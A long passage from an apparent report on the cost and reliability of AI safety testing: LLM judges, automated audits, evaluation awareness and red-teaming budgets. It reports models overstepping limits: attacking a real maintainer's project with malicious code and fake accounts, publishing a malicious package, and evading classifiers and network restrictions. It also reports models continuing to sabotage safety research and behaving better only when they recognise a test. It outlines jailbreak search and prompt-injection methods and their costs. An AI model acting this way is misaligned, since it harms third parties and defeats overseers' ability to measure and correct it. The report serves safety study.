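The lab has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled cases, and for a rare behaviour a small error in specificity makes the estimated rate useless. If the judge cleared 99% of harmless rollouts, it would flag 1.89% of all rollouts. A lab that still believed the specificity was 98% would then calculate a true rate of −0.1%. With 200 labelled harmless rollouts, the standard error of the specificity is about one percentage point, as large as the rate the lab wants to measure. Reducing the standard error of the corrected rate to 0.1 percentage points would take about 25,000 labelled harmless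 rollouts.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs were similar. In an earlier check on 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. The specificity estimate came from only 94 pairs, so its standard error is about 1.8 points. That error is tolerable if similar pairs are common, but it would be too large for measuring a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time.

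It is often cheaper to have a person read everything the judge flags. In the example, that means reading 288 rollouts, which costs about $444 at the earlier price of $1.54 for a quick check. The review removes the 198 false alarms and leaves 90 confirmed violations. The lab still doesn't know how many violations the judge missed, and looking for them at random is slow. Someone who read 500 unflagged rollouts would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed violations.

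The lab could instead plant 100 known violations and count how many the judge catches. If it catches 90, its sensitivity is probably between 84% and 96%, which puts the true rate in this batch between 0.94% and 1.07%. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, though, which would make the estimated rate too low.

### Combining many cheap verdicts with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from an expert's verdicts on a random sample and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky draw. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests a refined version, PPI++, which works like this:

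**estimate = expert rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on the sample)**

Suppose experts read 1,000 of the 10,000 rollouts and find violations in 1.3%. The judge flags 3.2% of those 1,000 but 2.88% of the full set, so the sample probably has a higher violation rate than the full set. λ sets how much weight to give the judge. Here, 31.2% of flagged rollouts and 0.1% of unflagged ones are real violations, and the best λ is roughly the difference, 0.31. The estimated violation rate for the full set is then 1.3% + 0.31 × (2.88% − 3.2%) = 1.2%.

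In this example, the judge adds only about as much as another 330 expert labels would. If the behaviour occurred in 30% of rollouts, the same judge would make the 1,000 expert labels as useful as about 3,600. A cheap judge therefore saves much more expert time on common behaviours than on rare ones, which already need the most runs.

The older correction lets a lab measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for the next model, whereas PPI++ generally needs new expert labels for each one. Lee and colleagues show that these measurements still work when the mix of cases changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

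Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can change a lot from one model to another. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, though it did better on Qwen's. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. No formula can fully correct for a judge this weak, and a lab that reuses an old check to save on labelling could rank its models in the wrong order.

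### Where cheap judges fail

Reading a long transcript once is affordable. A 315-step rollout that adds 1,000 tokens per step produces a 315,000-token transcript, which costs about $1.60 to read at $5 per million tokens. Grading is harder when the transcript exceeds the judge's context window. When a submission is too long, PaperBench's judge ranks the files and reads only the ten most relevant. A deception test that used a similar shortcut could miss a lie in the agent's report at step 300 that contradicts a tool's output at step 20.

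Some harms don't appear in the transcript. An agent may report that it has deleted a customer's records when they are still in the database, and a judge that reads only the report can't tell. A program that queries the database can detect this, but the lab has to write the check and keep the environment running. PaperBench runs each submission on a fresh machine before grading it. Its o3-mini judge scored 0.94 when it checked whether results matched the original paper and 0.72 when it had to decide from the source code whether a method was correct.

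Grading only the final state has the opposite weakness. PaperBench's judge doesn't read the agent's transcript, so it can't check how the agent got its results. Starace and colleagues separately searched the logs for use of forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

A judge from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots or favour its style. Keeman and Keeman had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade 3,000 chatbot replies, including some from their own families. Google's Gemini scored its own family's replies 0.99 points higher on a five-point scale than the other two judges did. Much of this gap was general leniency, since Gemini also scored the full set of replies 0.70 points higher on average than the other two did.

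Keeman and Keeman report no favouritism by the other two judges, but the average scores leave some doubt about Claude. The scores it gave were about 0.6 points below the other judges' overall, but only 0.12 below theirs on replies from its own family. Claude may have graded those replies more leniently, or they may have been better, leaving less room for disagreement.

How2Everything found no such problem with rankings, which stayed the same whether the judge came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But labs use related models as judges for safety tests. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to score how closely Opus 4.8 followed the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and acknowledged in the system card that the scores may inherit the older model's biases.

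Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. Gemini flagged 9.7% of replies to people in crisis as failures and Claude flagged 30.8%, so averaging their scores would hide some of the failures Claude found. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found behaviours on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Keeman and Keeman offer their own judge as an independent alternative, but it is built on Gemma, another Google model, so its independence comes only from the new training labels.

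Judges become less reliable when something is optimised against them. The best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output most likely to count as harmful. With so many attempts, even a very low false-alarm rate can make the attack look successful. In the paper's main example, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

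The same thing can happen when a lab trains a model against a judge, because the model may learn whatever the judge scores highly instead of the behaviour the lab wants. It doesn't always happen. How2Everything used its small judge as a training reward, and the gains held up when other judges graded the results. A lab that trains against one judge should still use a different one for its safety tests, preferably from another family, and have people check a sample.

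### Whether the available judges decide what gets tested

Judges influence which behaviours researchers test. The most direct evidence is ReliableBench, a test released with *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers started with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and kept the 41 whose responses judges graded most accurately, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. This is a sensible way to get a more trustworthy score, but it selects the harms that are easiest for judges to recognise. The researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be much harder to judge than explicit violence, and warn that current safety tests may already favour the easier categories.

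Judge models have made it practical for the first time to test many open-ended behaviours on a large scale. Before them, researchers often graded written instructions by counting the words in common with a reference answer, which is a poor measure of whether the instructions work. A person would need about 690 hours to read DecepEval's 27,576 rollouts at a minute and a half each, and few academic groups could pay for that. Without a judge model, they would probably run a much smaller test or a multiple-choice one.

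Researchers also sometimes pay for a better grader when the cheap one fails. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* considers a cheaper classifier, rejects it as unsuitable for its question, and uses a large judge despite the cost.

The lack of a reliable automated judge therefore seems to limit the size of a test more than it prevents the test. On empathy, Keeman and Keeman's three large judges had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 is chance, so a lab couldn't rely on any of them to grade thousands of replies. The lab could still pay a psychologist to rate a couple of hundred. The result would have wide error bars and might look weak in a system card next to a refusal test with 20,000 automatically graded prompts, even if it were more informative about how the model treats people in distress.

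## Running automated audits and checking what they miss

A lab that can't pay people to conduct and read thousands of test conversations can hand most of the work to other models. In an automated audit, an investigator model runs the target model through simulated scenarios, and a judge model scores the target's behaviour. This covers many more kinds of behaviour than experts could test by hand for the same money. It is less clear whether the scores predict what the target does in long, realistic jobs.

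### How an audit works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the procedure in detail:

1. Researchers write scenario descriptions. The Opus 5 audit used about 1,600, mostly handwritten, covering attempts at misuse, opportunities to misbehave and routine work with simulated users.
2. The investigator runs each scenario, in this case twice, for a total of about 3,200 sessions. It writes the model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of the model's tools. It can also rewind and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.
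3. The judge reads each session and scores it on several dozen dimensions, from flattery to help with biological weapons.
4. People read a sample. Experts read hundreds of transcripts for the Opus 5 alignment assessment, which included the audit and other tests.

Anthropic used two investigators, Mythos and a version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards. Removing the safeguards presumably made Opus more willing to play a criminal. Mythos 5 was the judge, so one Claude model graded another. The audits have grown quickly. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, lists 2,300 sessions, about 1,150 scenarios and roughly 30 dimensions for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders can run similar audits with Petri, the open-source tool that Anthropic also used for external comparisons in its Mythos Preview system card.

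Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the three models in a session together read a million tokens and wrote 100,000, the session would cost $12 and the whole audit about $38,000. Those token counts are a guess, and the true cost could be several times higher, but a lab could still afford it. Expert review of the sessions is harder to pay for, since one expert spending 15 minutes on each would need 800 hours.

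### What breadth buys and what averages hide

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with three other Claude models on every dimension. Adding a dimension costs little because the judge already reads the transcripts. For Opus 5, Anthropic added dimensions for condescension, skipping a required human approval and proposing security shortcuts. The audit scored Opus 5 as slightly more condescending than the other models, and staff who tried it had made the same complaint.

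A broad audit is also harder to pass by training for the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases much like the fictional dilemmas in one test. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits did not. A lab that could afford only the narrow test would have thought the training had worked. For Opus 5, Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by keeping the prompts, tools and detailed scenario designs in its alignment tests separate from those in its training, and it marks any exceptions.

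But the averages can hide serious failures. The judge scores every session on every dimension, so even a conversation about someone's finances gets a score for political propaganda. Suppose 32 of the 1,600 scenarios give the model a chance to attack a stranger's computer, and it does so in half of those 64 sessions. If the judge gives the attacks 10 out of 10 and every other session 1, the average is 1.09, which looks almost perfect.

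Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and says they are mainly useful for comparing models. A planner could learn more from the same transcripts, at no extra cost, by also reporting the failure rate within the relevant scenarios. Doing so would show how limited the coverage is. With 32 independent scenarios and no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 9%.

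### Comparing the scores with other evidence

Feedback from people who tried Opus 5 before its release is one check on Anthropic's tests. Both staff and outside users complained about overconfident claims, sometimes based on data the model had made up. Anthropic's test for overconfidence checks whether the model looks up how an unfamiliar command works before running it. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum, higher than any previous Claude model. The test was cheap to score and measured a real kind of overconfidence, but not the kind users complained about. Anthropic says it will develop new scenarios and measures for that kind.

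As another check, the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test that starts a model partway through a research job in which it has already been sabotaging safety work, and counts how often it continues the sabotage. The table compares the results of AISI's tests with Anthropic's own assessments and with AISI's replay of a real attack, described below. The comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.

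| Model | Anthropic's assessment | Carried on sabotaging research | Attacked in AISI's replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | – | 0.8% | Frequently |
| Mythos 5 | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | 13.6% | In every sample, even after 16 corrections |
| Opus 5 | Better than both on most dimensions | 0.1% | Frequently |

Anthropic's ranking of Opus 5 above Mythos 5 fits the sabotage results. But Mythos 5 continued sabotage 17 times as often as Opus 4.8, a difference that the phrase "roughly comparable" doesn't convey. Opus 5, which had the best audit scores of any Claude model at the time, still attacked frequently in the replay. Audit scores seem to be a fair guide to which model behaves better overall, but a poor one to whether a model will do a particular dangerous thing.

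Audits also reveal little about how agents behave when they work together. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Opus 5 assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the audit barely covered multi-agent settings, and that Opus 5 might pass on unchecked claims from agents it was directing. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and plans to add multi-agent tests.

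Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring or deflecting problems. Having agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help, but naming one of them as safety lead did. A lab that tests agents only one at a time would miss this problem.

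Cost only partly explains this gap. If a team of five agents used five times as many tokens as one agent, each session would cost $60 and a full audit $192,000, based on the estimate above. That would matter to a university, but for a lab the work of writing good team scenarios is probably the bigger obstacle.

### Replaying an attack on real people

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*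 (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm.

The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode:

1. They took the agent's run up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, and compacted it into a summary.
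2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. An internal version of Petri made up the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether attacking the maintainer was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

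With about four edits, Mythos 5 described the attack as out of scope and harmful in more than half of the samples, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16 edits. Only adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary made a large difference, reducing attacks to three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all Claude models.

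This is some of the most direct evidence that a cheap test can give the wrong answer about a safety property. At Fable 5.2's prices, asking a question about a 5,000-token summary and getting a 500-token reply costs about 6 cents. Running the agent for 50 turns takes about 1.3 million input tokens, or about $10, if its record grows by 1,000 tokens per turn. A tester who only asked the question to save money would have concluded that Mythos 5 recognized it should not attack. In a sense it did, but this had little effect on its subsequent actions.

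The replay also counts in favour of automated audits, because the failure appeared in a simulation built with an audit tool. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking scenarios, ran eight models through them, and found the same kind of attack in models other than Mythos 5. At ten dollars a run, cost would not have stopped a lab from doing this before July. More likely, nobody had thought of the scenario or taken the early signs seriously enough.

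Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in these incidents and said that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both.

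Anthropic has since added a test for this failure. The Mythos 5.2 system card includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Opus 5 card, which came out six days before Anthropic disclosed the first incidents, has no such section. Anthropic's overall rating of alignment risk also rose from "very low" in the Opus 5 card to "low" by November.

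### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can make the model look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a setting with an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of rollouts. When the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

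The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and peralice tried only one change of wording because such measurements are expensive. The broader pattern is still worrying for anyone relying on cheap tests. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Opus 5.5 across the whole benchmark but seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often, so it may have improved mainly on traps it could recognise.

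In AISI's incident, the model's belief that it was in a test had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying, on weak evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. A model may behave worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary, even if it may behave better when it suspects that its ethics are being tested.

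Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This costs nothing to adopt, but it doesn't help testers interpret good behaviour, which is the harder problem. Opus 5.5 was the only model that didn't attack in the replay, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected that they were testing its alignment.

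Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. Opus 5 voiced fewer suspicions in its audit than the models Anthropic compared it with. Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, and counts the transcripts where that awareness seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

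cheema's complaint is that Anthropic publishes these shares with little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. Cost is a weak excuse for this. Anthropic could run the audit a second time with peralice's line added to every prompt, for perhaps another $38,000. That would show what happens when models are more certain of being in a test. Finding out what they do when they suspect nothing is harder, because somebody has to build a test that fools them.

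Evaluation awareness makes automated audits more expensive. An investigator can make up a tool's output for the price of the tokens, but the model being audited may detect something wrong with it. Anthropic now connects many audit sessions to real, isolated computers, some with copies of its internal code, and somebody has to set up and maintain these computers.

The spending also buys less with each generation of models. AISI used new methods to make its sabotage tests more realistic, and in runs that started from scratch, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. But when AISI asked it to tell real usage from an imitation, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because the model was too aware of the simulation for the researchers to trust its behaviour.

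Money can't always make a test realistic. Real internet access makes a hacking test more realistic than any simulation, and AISI used to allow it by default. AISI stopped doing so after Mythos 5 attacked real people. Even with real access, the model had claimed that those people were simulated.

A cheaper approach is to keep models from learning how labs test them. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering details of specific tests and oversight methods out of training text. The argument is plausible but so far mostly conceptual, and Cam's group is still running experiments on it.

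### Screening with audits and drawing on real logs

Labs can reasonably reply that an audit is only a screen. It points experts to the few hundred transcripts most worth reading, and they follow up with more realistic tests. This is a good use of a limited budget as long as the planner reserves money for the follow-up. But an audit can't detect a behaviour that its scenarios never give the model a chance to show, as was the case for most of the failures above.

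Drawing scenarios from real usage is a partial solution. Anthropic's Opus 5 audit included 163 scenarios that began with real sessions offering a good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work. It also continued real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless. A real session provides a convincing opening that nobody has to write, and it brings in situations that researchers might not have thought of. But the investigator or a sandbox has to take over from there, and the model may notice the change. Outside testers usually don't have logs of real sessions, so they are limited more by access than by money.

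A lab can also search its logs directly. Anthropic found the first three of its own incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to roughly 481 million, including those from training runs and many kinds of tests. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review.

Using two stages greatly reduces the cost. If each transcript had 20,000 tokens, reading the 9.2 million would cost about $1.5 million at Fable 5.2's list price, and reading all 481 million would cost $77 million. Anthropic pays less than list price for its own models, but the ratio would be the same.

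The larger search found the known incidents and nothing else as serious. But the earlier search's cheap filter had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR.

Logs can also reveal failures too rare for an audit to measure. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it checked. At that rate, 3,200 ordinary sessions would most likely contain no examples. But a search of the logs finds a failure only after it has happened, so it could not have prevented Mythos 5's attack on a maintainer's project in July.

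## Buying red teaming

A planner who buys red teaming pays for effort without knowing what it will find. The planner can hire experts by the hour or crowds of contractors, run open competitions, offer bounties, or use automated attacks. Many of these efforts look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in an area, such as chemical weapons, so it is far more useful to an attacker than a single harmful answer obtained by luck.

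### What each purchase costs and finds

Published accounts usually give the effort or the results but not the price, so the estimates here assume $200 an hour for an expert.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says the effort rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, or from about $33 to $1,400. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the institute had still broken every system it tested. The time needed also depends on the subject. Davies's team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a lab that red-teamed only biology would overestimate its safeguards.

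The largest recent red-teaming effort was on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government, outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards in the weeks before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Every thousand hours would cost $200,000 at the assumed rate. Anthropic also hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for some adversarial testing.

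Open competitions produce many more attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, and AISI invited the public to make anonymous AI agents break set rules, for example by revealing secrets. AISI counts 62,000 vulnerabilities found this way. If the competition cost $200,000, each vulnerability would have cost about $3, though many presumably come from the same few weaknesses.

Labs can also reuse the attacks from a competition. Gray Swan and its partners kept 1,130 attacks from a later competition, and a lab can try them on each new model for little more than the price of the tokens. But these collections go out of date. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it is retiring an earlier Gray Swan test as its main benchmark because Claude models have scored close to perfect for several releases.

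Anthropic also held a one-week bounty with Gray Swan, in which experts competed for prizes by attacking agents in 11 scenarios. A bounty that pays only for successful attacks costs least when nobody succeeds, but a lack of successes may be weak evidence that the system is safe. If a jailbreak takes 150 hours to find and pays $10,000, skilled people can earn more elsewhere and may not try.

Automated attacks are easier to repeat. Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through practice, to make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. At the earlier estimate of $1.75 per short agent rollout, those 8,000 attempts would cost $14,000, excluding the cost of training the attacker.

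| Purchase | Effort | Result | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI experts, earlier model | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak | $33 |
| AISI experts, later model | 7 hours | Universal jailbreak | $1,400 |
| Testers of Fable 5 | Thousands of hours | No universal jailbreak | $200,000 per thousand hours |
| Bounty, Sonnet 5 | One week, 11 scenarios | 0.19% of attacks succeeded | Prize pool not given |
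| Automated attacker, Sonnet 5 | 8,000 attempts | At least one success in 7 of 40 scenarios | $14,000 |

### Measuring safeguards by the cost of breaking them

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, express the strength of a model's safeguards as an attacker's cost. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, and their July 2026 results cover four leading models and five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The headline cost comes from a search in four steps:

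1. A program assembles 1,000 candidate attacks at random from a collection of mostly public techniques.
2. Each candidate is a cheap gamble, so it first faces only eight harmful requests per area. It survives in an area if it works on at least half of them.
3. Survivors face 24 new requests, then the full set of 72. A candidate that works on at least 75% of the full set counts as a universal jailbreak.
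4. The researchers divide what they spent on the model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found.

They also had one experienced red-teamer choose 500 candidates by hand.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of each | Found in 500 expert candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |
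| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 | 0 |

These averages imply that the random search cost only about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The expert's candidates worked much more often than the random ones (77% compared with 6% for Grok, and 46% compared with 2% for Gemini), but the price doesn't include the expert's time.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

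**attacker's cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works**

Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, 5% of candidates pass the eight-request screen, and 2% are universal jailbreaks. The attacker tries 50 candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak. Screening takes 8 attempts per candidate, and confirming one that passes takes another 95, so the attacker averages 12.75 attempts per candidate and spends about $128 in total. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts per candidate and spend $1,030. The full method also corrects for candidates that are near-copies of each other.

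This estimate of the cost of a first jailbreak is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area, excluding biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. The figure depends heavily on the method. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, while the estimate for a first jailbreak in the same area is $206. FAR.AI also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every area, but the full results include no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

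The researchers intend the $14,200 as a lower bound, calculated with the rule of three for a search that finds nothing. It looks rough because it is the same for every unbroken model and for attackers with and without the screen, although by their own formula screening should make an unsuccessful search about 13 times cheaper. The ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures, since it held up when they varied their assumptions.

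The grader may also have missed some jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, it missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Grader error can't fully explain the clean biology results, because the same method found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The 33% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 cases.

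The price leaves out several other things:

- It covers API fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, and not the work of building them or the risk of getting caught.
- It excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which the researchers say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.
- It covers chat only, with no agents.
- It doesn't check whether the harmful answers are accurate.

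A model with no universal jailbreak can still fail on individual requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful aims. It reports that both models resisted most attacks but had more weaknesses than the overall averages suggested.

### Falling yields and when to stop

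Early attempts usually find more than later ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an attacker succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The attacks were prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attempts two to ten added about 3.2 percentage points each, and the next 90 added only 0.3 each. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and more attempts of the same kind did little against them.

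A planner might therefore stop when the next find costs more than it is worth, which requires a way to value finds. Anthropic has proposed scoring cyber jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however clever it is. This helps a lab avoid paying for trivial finds, but valuing a serious one still takes judgement.

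Stopping a search because it has found nothing is riskier. If each hour has the same chance of success, 500 hours without success give 95% confidence only that an equally skilled attacker would need more than about 167 hours on average, and a lucky one could need far fewer.

How long the lab searches should therefore depend on how long the attacker could search. Suppose the lab is worried about someone with $10,000, enough to pay for 50 hours of an expert's time. The table shows how long the lab would have to search without finding anything to be 95% confident that this attacker's chance of success is below a given level.

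| Attacker's chance of success is below | Hours of searching per attacker hour | Total hours | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 216 | $43,000 |
| 10% | 28 | 1,420 | $284,000 |
| 5% | 58 | 2,920 | $584,000 |

By this measure, the thousands of hours spent red-teaming Fable 5 are decent evidence that one attacker with a week to spare would fail, but weak evidence that thousands of people sharing what they find would. The hours also count for less if the testers kept trying the same ideas. The testing needed to rule out a given attacker doesn't depend on the release date, so if a lab red-teams for whatever time is left before launch, its schedule determines how strong an attacker it can rule out.

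The events after Fable 5's launch show that the kind of search matters as well as its length. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released the model on June 9 and that the US government imposed export controls on June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1.

The bypass was narrow. It got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, and argued that the bypass was minor. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was harsher, describing the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. Both descriptions fit the evidence, because thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak don't rule out a narrow one. Anthropic trained a new classifier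 that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms in ordinary coding. It also began taking reports through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform. FAR.AI tested Fable after these changes, so its clean result doesn't show how the launch version would have performed.

### Comparing 500 expert hours with automated attacks

At $200 an hour, 500 hours of expert time cost $100,000. The same budget would pay for 20,000 automated candidates at $5 each, roughly what FAR.AI spent per candidate on Gemini.

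Suppose the model has 30 separate weaknesses, 20 in one-turn chat and 10 in agent work. Assume that 500 expert hours would find 50% of the chat weaknesses and 60% of the agent ones, and that the automated attacks, which are built for chat, would find 80% of the chat weaknesses and 10% of the agent ones. Assume too that each method finds new weaknesses more slowly as fewer remain, and that the two methods overlap only by chance.

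| How the $100,000 is spent | Chat weaknesses found | Agent weaknesses found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 expert hours | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 20,000 automated candidates | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Half on each | 13.7 | 4 | 17.7 |

The three options find almost the same number of weaknesses, but the automated search misses nine of the ten agent weaknesses. A planner who looked only at the number found would slightly prefer the automated search to the experts. If an agent weakness matters three times as much as a chat weakness, the experts score 28, the split scores 25.7 and the automated search scores 19.

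The split looks worse if the methods find the same weaknesses. Timm and colleagues found that their expert and random attacks did well against the same models in the same areas, with a correlation of 0.93, and concluded that the expert had mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. If the automated search also found every chat weakness the experts found, the split would find only about 15 weaknesses in total. The planner would then do better to use the program for chat and the experts only for agents.

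The experts also find fewer weaknesses per hour as they continue. Their first 250 hours would find 9.5 weaknesses at about $5,200 each, and the next 250 would find 6.5 at about $7,700 each. A lab could run a pilot of 50 or 100 hours to replace these assumed rates with its own.

### Whether automated attacks neglect agents

Cost can push red teaming towards chat, as FAR.AI's search shows. Running all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests for four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, before any follow-up messages, so the researchers screened the candidates. They left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many candidates and requests would have been too expensive. Adding agents would have made every attempt more expensive.

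Labs' tests of prompt injection are evidence against this, since the tests involve attacks on agents and much of the work is automated. The table shows Anthropic's results for two models, both tested with extended thinking and without the extra safeguards in its products.

| Test | Scale for each model | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live bounty | One week, 11 scenarios | 0.19% | 0.19% |
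| Coding, automated attacker | 8,000 attempts | 7.03% | 0.31% |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 2,800 attempts | 7.14% | 2.25% |
| Browser, professional red-teamers' attacks | 1,290 attempts | 31.5% | 0.93% |

The three larger tests would cost about $21,000 per model at $1.75 per attempt. The two models tied in the bounty, but Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack in the larger tests, especially in a browser. With Anthropic's browser safeguards on, almost no attacks succeeded against either model.

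A good score on reused attacks can be just as misleading. Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card reports the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, yet the browser attacks succeeded against the model 29.7% of the time without safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 then missed the live bounty because of the government's directive, and no testing budget could have changed that.

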